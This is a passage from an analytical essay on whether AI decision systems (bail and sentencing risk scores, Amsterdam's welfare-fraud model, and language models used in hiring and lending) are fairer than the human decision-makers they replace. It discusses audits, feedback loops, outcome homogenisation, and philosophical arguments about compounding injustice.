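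Judges responded to the scores. Offenders who just qualified as low-risk were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But total incarceration for nonviolent offenders did not change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

Young defendants were clearly worse off. They became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones, because the algorithm treats youth as a strong sign of risk. If judges had always followed its recommendations, the increase would have been 15 points. Judges' discretion, which did so much damage in the bail study, protected young people here. According to the 2024 journal version, strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall, so following the algorithm would have helped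 some defendants at the expense of the young.

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores changed racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' relative sentence lengths. In the courts that responded most to the scores, disparities increased, partly because Black defendants had higher scores on average and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same score.

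Stevenson and Doleac use the judges' leniency towards the young to challenge the earlier bail research. If judges know that young people are risky and spare them anyway, studies that count these decisions as failed predictions exaggerate how badly judges predict. This objection is strong for sentencing, where judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, but weaker for bail, where judges must by law consider only risk. Angelova and colleagues also found similar results when they examined defendants of different ages separately, so leniency towards the young is unlikely to explain the poor record of the judges they studied.

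Judges may reverse a bias when they receive a risk estimate. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about imaginary defendants, some rich and some poor. Without a risk estimate, the chance of incarceration was 59.5% for rich defendants and 45.8% for poor ones. With the estimate, it fell to 44.4% for the rich and rose to 61.2% for the poor, a reversal that testing the software alone would not have revealed.

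The form of the advice also affects judges' decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A recommendation to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. Many of the judges whom Stevenson and Doleac interviewed said that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who wouldn't have. Stevenson and Doleac suggest, but did not test, that a low score may protect judges from some of the blame. A court could therefore change who goes to jail by changing the recommendation attached to a score, without changing the algorithm's predictions.

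### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Governments seldom measure their caseworkers' bias before trying to automate part of the job, but officials in Amsterdam did. Caseworkers read each application for welfare and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), by journalists from *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, describes how the city built a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, catch more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

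Smart Check scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that could stand in for them. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

The first version of Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm was biased against foreigners by some measures but not by others. The figures come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, for which the city supplied test results by group.

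| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by every measure except the accuracy of its flags, since a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

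Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Replacing them with the first version would have shifted the higher risk of being wrongly flagged from women to men and from Dutch nationals to migrants. A single figure for "bias" would have hidden this shift, which matters a good deal to people in those groups.

The designers then changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave cases that had merited investigation less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one. For cases that had not merited investigation, they did the reverse. In tests, the gap between the nationalities almost disappeared, and the model seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, the city told the public that the model treated groups more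 equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The 2023 pilot, on nearly 1,600 real applications, did not confirm this. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were right hardly any more often, so more people must have faced a needless investigation. Lighthouse Reports attributes part of this to the training data, in which more than half of the past cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse found it harder to explain why the bias had reversed.

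Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. Team members had wanted about another year to improve the model.

Caseworkers, whose biases the city had already measured, went back to screening applications. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked, "Why do we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents?" His question would be more persuasive if the pilot had shown that the model was better than the caseworkers. According to the reported results, the model was biased in the same direction as they were, sent more people to investigators and was no more reliable at finding errors. Even someone who compared the model only with the caseworkers had good reason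 to stop the pilot.

The comparison itself is uncertain. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications during the pilot, but Lighthouse writes in its account of its methods that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse is right, the claim that the model was "no better than caseworkers" relies on data about earlier applicants. City staff also decided which flags were wrong, using a category that the city admitted was open to interpretation, so prejudiced judgments that the staff shared could have been counted as correct.

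Anke van der Vliet sits on a council of welfare recipients and advocates that opposed the model from the start. When journalists asked her about discrimination in the old process, she said her group had always called it discriminatory. She accepted step 1 of the argument, that existing decisions are biased, but rejected the conclusion.

### Language models in hiring and lending

Smart Check and the bail programs each do one task, but some employers and lenders now use large language models, which are general-purpose systems that write and interpret text. Many studies of bias in these models use a method that social scientists developed to study people. Researchers change only the name on an application and see whether the answer changes.

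In the best-known résumé study, from 2004, American employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often than applicants with Black-sounding names whose résumés were otherwise identical. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites both this study and a more recent audit, in which An and colleagues gave language models more than 360,000 randomised résumés. Models including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both since superseded, scored Black men lower and Black women higher, so an average for all Black applicants could have made the models look fair.

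These two results do not show that models are fairer than recruiters. The employers decided whether to call someone, while the models gave scores, and they judged different résumés about two decades apart. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) measures something closer to a callback, the difference between the probability of a yes from a model for a man and for a woman, across thirteen models. But recruiters' bias today might also differ from the 2004 figure. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 47% of Americans expect AI to be better than people at treating applicants alike, but that it is unclear whether AI is more equitable. The claim that humans are still the biggest source of bias in hiring may be true, but these studies do not establish it for language models.

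A language model's bias also depends on how people use it. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) asked a model to act as a loan officer and set mortgage rates. In one set-up, when the model played a white officer, it charged Black applicants 0.21 percentage points more, or about $630 a year on a $300,000 loan. When the researchers supplied more financial information and signalled race only through the applicant's university, the difference shrank to 0.02 points. A bank that tested a model with one set of instructions and used it with another would therefore learn little about how the model treats its customers.

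*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on preparing mortgage applications. The best commercial model scored 80.8% on a measure that penalizes both missed and mistaken answers. Models were also systematically biased in whom they perceived as foreign, and this bias was linked to non-English names. A calibration method raised the best score to 83.6% and reduced the bias. These results show defects in the models, but a bank would need loan officers' results on the same files to know whether to prefer the officers.

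*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lender whose machine-learning model did not use race or gender. The model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers, who therefore got relatively favourable prices. Including race and gender would have corrected both errors, but lenders leave them out to comply with fair-lending laws. The selective labels problem also applies here, because nobody knows whether applicants would have repaid loans they never received.

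### Bambauer and Zarsky's case for the human baseline

Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, complain that people who find bias in a program often call for a return to human judgement without asking whether it would be fairer. One of their examples is a program that the computer science department at the University of Texas used to score applicants. Critics faulted the program because it had learned from past admissions decisions. People had made those decisions, so returning to human judgement would bring back the source of the suspected bias.

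They argue that no system can be best in every respect, because accuracy, equal treatment, privacy and openness conflict. Where the law doesn't settle which should come first, a system is "fair enough" if its designers weighed the trade-offs and left no needless flaws. This standard is more demanding than the no-worse version of the argument. The British police software might be less biased than detectives and still fail it, if an available update would have reduced its bias without making it worse in another way.

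Bambauer and Zarsky also claim that algorithms "as actually implemented" tend to improve race and gender disparities. They cite the New York bail study, a hiring algorithm that would have helped minority applicants, and research in which machine learning removed the bias of human loan examiners while raising profits. But the bail study is a simulation, and they describe the hiring study as a model of what would have happened. They also cite research on a law that required judges to consider risk scores. Detention fell until judges returned to their old habits, and the racial gap showed no promising reduction. Given these findings and the results from Virginia and Amsterdam, their claim about algorithms in practice is too strong. Their more modest claim, that returning to human decisions is not necessarily better and might be worse, is well supported.

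### What a fair comparison has to measure

To compare a program's bias with that of the people it replaces, both need to judge the same cases, and someone who doesn't know which of them flagged a case needs to determine whether it should have been flagged. That reviewer also needs to check cases that neither flagged, to find the ones both missed. Amsterdam could have had investigators check a random sample of unflagged applications, though some of those investigations would have been needless. Courts can't release dangerous defendants at random to see what happens, so bail researchers have to rely on the differences between lenient and strict judges.

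The comparison also has to cover the system as staff use it, with the real threshold, instructions and powers to override. The most direct method is to randomly choose which decision-makers get the tool. Philadelphia did this in 1981, when 8 of 16 judges received bail guidelines based on statistical predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues report that, across 1,920 cases, judges with the guidelines released more of the lowest-risk defendants and fewer of the highest-risk ones. A trial like this measures the combined effect of the tool and the judge, but it can't measure every effect of scale, such as what happens when many institutions adopt the same program.

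Errors then have to be counted separately for each group, under both the old arrangement and the new one, because a smaller gap between groups can mean that one group is doing worse. This takes many cases. Suppose a pilot covers 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flags 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%, like the one in Amsterdam. That is only 18 more women than men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, had warned Amsterdam that its corrections might lead to worse treatment of women with a migration background, even if migrants as a whole were not treated worse. A pilot of 1,600 people would include far fewer than 800 such women, so it could easily miss that harm.

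## Does copying an existing bias leave things as they were?

The argument that AI only mirrors society assumes that a system which reproduces society's bias adds nothing to it. Xiang (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who’s the Fairest of Them All?*, calls AI "a mirror" and considers it a red herring to ask whether people or machines are more biased. She doesn't treat this as an excuse, and wants developers to make the reflection fairer. Anyone who does must show that copying a bias is harmless. But a copied bias can grow, repeatedly disadvantage the same people, and distort the records used to train the next system.

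### How a model can exaggerate a bias

Suppose managers choosing between an equally qualified man and woman pick the man 53 times in 100. A program trained to predict their choices finds no other difference between the candidates, so its best guess is always the man, which is right 53% of the time. If the company follows these predictions, it will hire the man every time.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) measured this effect in an experiment and then tested whether it spread to the model's users. Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people sets of twelve faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on the 5,000 answers. A new group judged further sets, saw the model's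 answer to each one and could then change their own.

| Who judged the faces | Answered "more sad" (correct share: 50%) |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| Model trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New group, before working with the model | 49.9% |
| New group, first round with the model | 50.7% |
| New group, last round with the model | 61.4% |

The new group's figures count only the answers people gave before seeing the model's judgments of the same faces. The people had therefore become more biased themselves and were not just deferring to the model.

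When people took the model's place, the bias did not grow. People who studied the first group's answers said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group. Another group who saw those people's answers stayed close to where they had started. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the model, compared with 11% of disagreements with another person. Those who worked with the model but believed it was a person picked up less of its bias, so the label "AI" caused part of the effect.

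The model exaggerated the bias because the first group's answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot retrained it on correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias was also 3 percentage points. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of them "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. In the New York bail study, a program that imitated judges did better than the judges because it removed their inconsistency. The same consistency can make a bias worse, since an erratic manager with a slight preference for men will sometimes hire the woman, while a program that applies that preference consistently may never do so.

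The effect also appeared with a commercial product. Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, showed white men in 85% of its pictures of a financial manager. Participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six people of different races and sexes. They chose a white man 32% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A comparison group who looked at abstract patterns showed no such increase.

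Accurate systems had the opposite effect. In a task that involved judging the movement of dots, the average error in people's own judgements fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points when they worked with an accurate algorithm. They recognised that this algorithm had influenced them, but underestimated the equally strong influence of a biased one.

These were short tasks with little at stake, and Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effects last. Professionals may also be harder to influence, since Virginia's judges seemed to use their risk scores less over time. But the experiments do show that a model trained on biased decisions can be more biased than those decisions. Supporting the claim that a system merely reflects society therefore requires measuring the bias in both.

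### One model for many employers

A bias can stay the same size and still do more harm if it always falls on the same people. Outcome homogenisation means that the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with. It can happen without software, but shared or similar systems may make it more common.

Suppose 1,000 qualified applicants each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer independently and wrongly rejects half of them. The chance that all ten reject a particular applicant is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about one applicant gets no offer. Now suppose all ten employers use a single model that also wrongly rejects half. They all reject the same 500 applicants, who get no offers. In both cases, each employer has the same error rate and the ten make 5,000 offers in total.

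| Employers using the shared model | Employers deciding independently | Qualified applicants with no offer (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 16 |
| 8 | 2 | 125 |
| 9 | 1 | 250 |
| 10 | 0 | 500 |

A more accurate model would not necessarily solve the problem. If the shared model wrongly rejected only 20% of qualified applicants, every employer would make far fewer mistakes than before, but the number of qualified applicants with no offer would rise from one in 1,000 to 200 in 1,000. The no-worse version of the argument leaves this out because it compares the model with one recruiter at a time.

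Real recruiters are not independent. If all ten already rejected every woman, a shared model that did the same would change nothing. But prejudice varies between employers. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which 21% of American firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview. Someone who faced prejudice at one of those firms had a better chance elsewhere, and would lose that chance if every firm adopted a model that had learned from the most biased firms.

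The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that the scale of the exclusion makes it wrong. In their view, an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish but doesn't wrong the applicants he turns away, because he doesn't owe it to them to pursue his own interests efficiently. (Rejecting someone for their race is wrong even if it happens only once.) But if most employers in a field apply the same arbitrary rule, some people lose access to an important part of life. That harm is serious enough to need a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Even a rule that helps employers find good workers may not be justified.

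Machine learning can easily produce arbitrary rules. In one of Creel and Hellman's examples, the few graduates of a particular college in the training data all happen to have defaulted on their loans. A model could learn to refuse that college's graduates, and then every bank that used it would refuse them. Rival companies that train on the same data may end up with the same rule, so breaking up a monopoly might not solve the problem. The usual fairness tests might not catch it either, because a model can treat men and women equally on average and still fail the same individuals every time.

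Bommasani and colleagues measure this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. The ratio is 1 for ten independent employers and 512 for ten that use the shared model. The researchers then trained models on credit and census records, giving every model the same people's records in some trials and a separate sample in others. Sharing the records generally raised the ratio but left error rates almost unchanged, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the difference. An audit by race could also miss the problem, because the ratios were higher for individuals than for racial groups.

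Their results for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks, were mixed. In tests on photographs, models built on the same foundation model failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch did, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. With text, the result depended on how the researchers adapted the model. So models that share a component don't always fail the same people.

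#### Failures that several commercial systems share

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues looked for the same pattern in products already on sale. On each of eleven test datasets, they compared three systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On one speech-recognition test, the systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. 12.9% of the recordings were misheard by all three, compared with the 2.7% expected if the systems had failed independently.

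Some recordings and pictures are difficult, which explains part of the overlap. But all three systems also failed on some pictures that human labellers found easy.

Updates did little for the people whom every system failed. Between 2020 and 2022, when a system improved, 27% of the errors it could have fixed were cases that both rival systems also got wrong, but these cases made up only about 10% of the errors it did fix. One update to an Amazon product that judges whether a text is positive or negative fixed 78 such cases, but the product began to fail on 78 others that its rivals also got wrong. Most of the improvement was on cases that the rival systems already got right. A developer can therefore report steady progress while the number of people whom every system fails stays the same.

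The results for skin disease are more favourable to AI. Toups and colleagues compared two models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, and the doctors were more likely than the models to be right or wrong about the same patients. But the models' overlap varied with skin colour, while the doctors' showed no significant difference. On the darkest skin, both models failed 8.2% more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and on the lightest skin 1.5% less often. With only two models and two doctors, this is weak evidence about medicine in general, but it shows that a model can introduce a racial disparity that the people it learned from or replaced did not have.

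Employers may lose out too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that when several firms adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each firm on its own. An employer who picks the best tool available can therefore contribute to a worse result for everybody.

The commercial systems in these tests are now several years old, and newer evidence on language models is less direct. In the résumé audit by An and colleagues, models from rival companies all tended to score Black men lower, so a Black man marked down by one model could face the same bias from a competitor's. This doesn't show that the models would reject the same individuals, which is what Toups and colleagues measured. But if employers replace recruiters who have different prejudices with models that share the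 same biases, applicants who face bias at one employer will be less likely to escape it at another.

### Decisions that create their own evidence

In a feedback loop, a system's decisions produce the data for its next decisions. In predictive policing, the standard example, police use software to forecast where crime will happen, send patrols there, and feed the crimes those patrols record into the next forecast.

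In a simple hypothetical model of what can go wrong, a city has two districts, A and B. Each month the software divides the patrols between them in proportion to the crimes recorded in each the month before. The number of crimes a patrol records depends on how much crime there is in its district. The table gives district A's share of the patrols.

| Time | Equal crime, only patrols record it | Equal crime, half the records come from residents' calls | 10% more crime in A, only patrols record it |
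|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| After 1 month | 60% | 55% | 52% |
| After 12 months | 60% | 50% | 76% |
| After 24 months | 60% | 50% | 91% |

In the first case, an old prejudice has left A with 60% of the patrols although both districts have the same amount of crime. Patrols in A then record 60% of the crimes, so the forecast appears correct every month and the prejudice never fades. In the last case, the city starts without any prejudice, but each patrol in A finds 10% more crime than a patrol in B. The ratio of A's patrols to B's therefore grows by 10% a month, and after two years A has almost ten times as many, far out of proportion to the difference in crime.

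In the middle case, residents' calls break the loop because people report crimes whether or not a patrol is nearby. This works only if residents of both districts are equally willing to call the police.

The model shows that a feedback loop can occur, but not how often it does. A police chief who sends officers wherever arrests were highest last month will create the same loop without software, so a defender of the argument can fairly say that such loops already existed. But this reply gives up the claim that the records reflect society, because records produced by such a loop mostly reflect where the police went.

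Fraud checks can produce the same kind of loop, since officials learn whether a claim is fraudulent only if they investigate it. The Department for Work and Pensions partly guards against this by also reviewing some randomly chosen low-risk requests. If the department uses those results when it retrains its model, it can find fraud in requests the model rated low-risk and compare groups the model wrongly flagged with people it did not flag.

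Image generators could create a longer feedback loop, in which their pictures help train later models. Xiang writes that developers collect most large sets of training images from the web, and Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate that 15 billion AI-generated images are already circulating there. If later models learn from pictures in which 85% of financial managers are white men, they may reproduce that share as if it were accurate. Glickman and Sharot did not test this, but they showed that such pictures can change people's judgements, which could in turn affect the rest of the training data, since people produce it.

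### Whether people object less to a biased algorithm

People who blame society for a system's bias may also draw attention away from whoever built it. Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, notes that critics and defenders of AI both point to biased data, and that defenders can do so "to deflect responsibility" by placing the problem's source outside AI. He argues that building a system to reproduce existing conditions is a political choice, because it preserves inequalities that a different design might have reduced.

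This deflection would do extra harm if the public accepted it, because anger helps make organisations change. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues described to about 800 Americans a technology company that hired almost no women because its first screening stage gave women lower ratings. Half read that a human resources specialist had given the ratings, and half that an algorithm had. Participants' outrage averaged 73 out of 100 when the specialist discriminated and 61 when the algorithm did.

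Participants thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice, and this statistically explained the difference. The researchers found the same pattern with racial and age discrimination. They also found it in a sample of 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, though the effect there was smaller. Ignorance of the technology doesn't seem to be the reason, because among employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap between their outrage at a person and at an algorithm. In another experiment, participants were less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated.

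But people did not always excuse the company. When Bigman and colleagues asked about outrage at the company itself, participants were angrier at one that screened applicants with an algorithm than at one that used a person, even before they heard of any discrimination. After they heard of it, they were about equally outraged at both. Outrage also depended on who had made the software. On a seven-point scale, it averaged 5.0 when the programmers worked for a company known for treating women well and 5.8, about the same as for a human discriminator, when they worked for one known for sexism. This difference in outrage is a poor guide to harm, because the applicants lost the same jobs in both cases.

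Later research casts doubt on how far the finding extends. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a person. The two results are compatible, since someone can be less angry about an act and still hold the organisation fully responsible for it. However, participants assigned public bodies less responsibility when an outside supplier had developed the algorithm. British police use face-matching software from an outside supplier, so if people in Britain react the same way, they may blame the police less for its errors than if the police had developed the software themselves.

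Sarial-Abi (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, found that members of legally protected groups respond more negatively when an algorithm seems to put people into social categories as humans do. People may therefore react most leniently to an algorithm they see as a neutral calculation, even if it has the same effect as prejudice.

These experiments all used descriptions of discrimination or surveys of opinion. They support the claim that people can react less strongly to a bias when it comes from software, at least in hiring, but not the stronger claim that organisations escape blame by automating.

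### When a biased algorithm is easier to fix

Mullainathan, who also worked on the New York bail study, gave the best reply to these objections, which is that discrimination by an algorithm is easier to find and correct than discrimination by a person. Much of the evidence on finding discrimination supports him. To detect bias among recruiters in 2004, researchers had to send employers fictitious résumés and wait for calls, whereas An and colleagues could put hundreds of thousands through language models. A tester can also give a program the same application twice with only the name changed, but a recruiter may remember the first one or be in a different mood when reading the second.

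A correction to a shared model can also reach every employer at once. In the example of the ten employers, cutting the model's wrongful rejections from 50% to 25% would get offers for 250 more applicants in every 1,000. Retraining ten recruiters is slower, and some may not change. Glickman and Sharot's results suggest that people who work with a more accurate system may also become more accurate themselves.

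This advantage exists only if testers have access to the system, a reliable record of which decisions were wrong, and information about which groups people belong to. The Department for Work and Pensions lacked that information for ethnicity. The system must also behave in use as it did in the test. Amsterdam's designers nearly eliminated one bias in testing, then found the opposite bias in the pilot. This is harder to ensure with language models, because their bias can change with the set-up, as it did in the mortgage experiment.

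Correcting a bias also requires someone willing to accept the drawbacks. Amazon abandoned a résumé-screening tool that had marked down applications containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain", an example that Bigman and colleagues used as the basis for their experiments. British police chiefs had an easier fix, which was to raise the match threshold, but they gave it up when forces complained about lost leads. Owners of an algorithm have less excuse for leaving a bias in place when it is easy to correct, so Mullainathan's reply is a reason to prefer algorithms only where the owners do make the corrections.

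Outcome homogenisation is harder to find than bias in a single program. Each of the ten employers could audit its own hiring, find the same error rate as before and conclude that nothing had changed. Somebody would have to compare all ten sets of decisions to see that every employer had rejected the same 500 people. Toups and colleagues point out that individual companies often can't see each other's decisions and have no incentive to act alone, so they recommend that governments monitor the combined results.

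## Does it matter that the injustice came first?

A defender of an AI system can admit that it repeats or even enlarges an existing bias, and still point out that someone else committed the original injustice. Suppose a lender turns down a woman because her income is low. Her employers paid her less because she is a woman, but the lender had no part in that. The lender's information about her income is correct, and people on low incomes do default more often. On this view, the lender has made no error and done no wrong, and her complaint is against her employers.

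### Compounding an earlier injustice

In an example from a talk summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm*, a lender refuses a woman a loan because she is underpaid. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that the lender still has a moral reason not to refuse her. In Hellman's sense, someone compounds an injustice by taking the injustice or its direct effects as a reason for acting, and thereby deepening or prolonging the harm to the victim. Whoever does this bears some responsibility for the extra harm, though less than whoever caused the injustice.

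Hellman's clearest case is a life insurer that charges a woman more because her partner has abused her. Abuse raises her risk of dying, so the higher price accurately reflects her risk. But she would suffer financially, as well as physically and emotionally, because of what her partner did.

Injustice can make a system's data inaccurate, as when sexist managers underrate the women who work for them. It can also change the facts that accurate data record, as with the loan applicant's income. Better data would help the women but not the loan applicant, whose income is already recorded correctly. Hellman expects inaccuracy to become less of a problem as data collection improves, which would leave accurate records of unjust conditions as the larger concern.

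Leaving income out of the calculation may not help. In another of Hellman's examples, Darnell, a Black man, earns less because employers have discriminated against him. A lender tries to avoid penalising people like him by replacing income with credit history, health and marital status. But low pay may have damaged his credit, the stress of discrimination may have damaged his health, and men who earn less are less likely to marry. Machine learning might find factors that predict repayment and are less affected by past discrimination, but Hellman warns that developers will have to direct it to look for them.

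If Hellman is right, step 1 of the argument counts against its conclusion, because the earlier injustice that the defender cites as an excuse for the harm is an extra reason to avoid that harm. This holds only when the system uses the effects of an injustice against the people who suffered it. The Department for Work and Pensions' mistakes about claimants aged 55 to 65 don't obviously qualify, since nobody has shown that an earlier injustice made these claimants look like fraudsters. Police face matching comes closer, because if officers detained a man out of prejudice and kept his photograph, a false match years later adds to the original injustice.

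Hellman stresses that other reasons can outweigh this one. Someone may leave a violent partner, even if he is violent because he was abused himself and the separation will add to his suffering. A lender also has good reason to avoid loans that people can't repay. Hellman accepts that her principle may affect only the closest decisions. If a bank normally requires a 95% chance of repayment, the principle might secure a loan for a woman at 94% but not for one at 70%.

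Hellman thinks this reason is decisive in the insurance case. But an insurer that charged abuse victims the ordinary price and spread the cost across all its customers could lose customers to cheaper rivals, so insurers may need a law that binds them all. She cites a count of 42 US states that prohibit at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

The lender can't be certain why a particular woman's pay is low. Hellman answers that it should act on the best evidence available, and that the reason against using the system weakens as injustice becomes a less likely explanation. A defender of the system can accept all this and still use it, but then has to show that the benefits outweigh this additional reason against it.

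### Eidelson's focus on the pattern

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, agrees that accurate predictions can be morally troubling, but doubts that past injustice is the reason. He thinks two other concerns explain Hellman's examples. First, by charging abused women more, the insurer makes life harder for people who are already badly off through no fault of their own, which would be bad even if illness had caused their misfortune. Second, by treating abuse as one more factor in a price, the insurer may seem to accept it. Eidelson sees nothing left for Hellman's principle to explain beyond these two concerns.

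Eidelson imagines a prison that grants early release on the basis of a personality test for violent tendencies. One man fails because childhood abuse affected his personality. The abuse doesn't matter to the prison, which would find the test just as useful in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the prison owes this man only what it owes anyone else who is as badly off, as responsible for his situation and as dangerous. In a reply that Eidelson quotes, Hellman suggests that their intuitions may simply differ.

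This criticism is stronger against the loan example than the insurance one. An insurer cares about a history of abuse only because someone committed the abuse, but a lender would want to know applicants' incomes even in a society that paid women fairly. Hellman's best answer comes from her discussion of an employer who rejects applicants from unjustly underfunded schools. She argues that employers choose their criteria and how to weigh them, and that they can't ignore that injustice left some applicants with fewer skills.

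Eidelson's own objection is that such decisions sustain patterned inequality, in which disadvantage follows visible traits such as race or sex. This pattern does damage that the same amount of inequality spread at random would not. Employers start to treat race as a sign of skill, and people who expect rejection have less reason to acquire it. Where neighbourhoods and social networks are segregated, one person's bad luck also leaves friends and relatives with fewer contacts and opportunities. When the public already looks down on a group, it tends to regard the group's hardship as normal.

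A program that picks the people most likely to succeed will extend the pattern even if it is perfectly accurate. Real programs make it worse, because disadvantaged people who would succeed have less in common with the people who succeeded in the past, so the program is more likely to overlook them.

Eidelson thinks the case for breaking up the pattern would be just as strong if it had arisen innocently. His view therefore also covers rules that compound no injustice, such as a minimum height for prison guards, which excludes many women even though their height isn't the result of an injustice. But his argument does depend on consequences. If a bank relaxed its mortgage criteria and many of its new Black borrowers then lost their homes, the change might worsen the pattern, in which case his argument would favour the old criteria.

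A defender of the system therefore needs different evidence to answer Hellman and Eidelson. Showing that a disadvantage did not come from injustice would answer Hellman, but Eidelson would still want to know whether the system will deepen the pattern. Hellman also thinks a lender can wrong the woman it refuses, whereas Eidelson is concerned with what many refusals do to everyone the pattern affects. One refusal hardly changes the pattern, so his view is a better guide to a lender's policy than to what the lender owes a particular applicant.

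### Rejecting the algorithm and keeping the prediction

Human judges can also compound injustice and extend patterns. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson argues that all prediction assumes the future will resemble the past, so any method will project past inequality into the future. In 2018, more than a hundred American civil rights organisations said that courts should not use risk assessment tools in pretrial decisions. Mayson replies that without the tools, judges would still make predictions from much the same evidence, including criminal records. She compares this to swapping a precise mirror for a cloudy one, since the inequality would remain but be harder to see.

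She calculates that in 2017 American police arrested Black people at about seven times the white rate for murder and robbery, and at least twice the white rate for every category of crime except three involving alcohol. A program that accurately predicts arrests will therefore tend to rate Black defendants as riskier.

There are two possible reasons for the difference, and they need different remedies. One is policing. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, for example, but police arrest Black people for it much more often. Where arrests are a poor guide to crime, Mayson would stop using them to predict it. The other is that offending rates really differ, which she would attribute to segregation and lack of opportunity, not to anything innate. In that case, adjusting the program can only hide the difference. To equalise error rates, the program might have to label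 white defendants high-risk at a 15% chance of rearrest and Black defendants only at 25%. Two people with a 20% chance would then get different labels because of their race.

Mayson's point helps the defender against critics who want to return to unaided judges, but even there it has limits. Judges do more than predict. In Virginia, they spared many young offenders whom the risk scores marked as dangerous. Some alternatives, such as checking benefit claims at random, also involve no prediction. Mayson herself accepts that the evidence for algorithms' greater accuracy is not conclusive.

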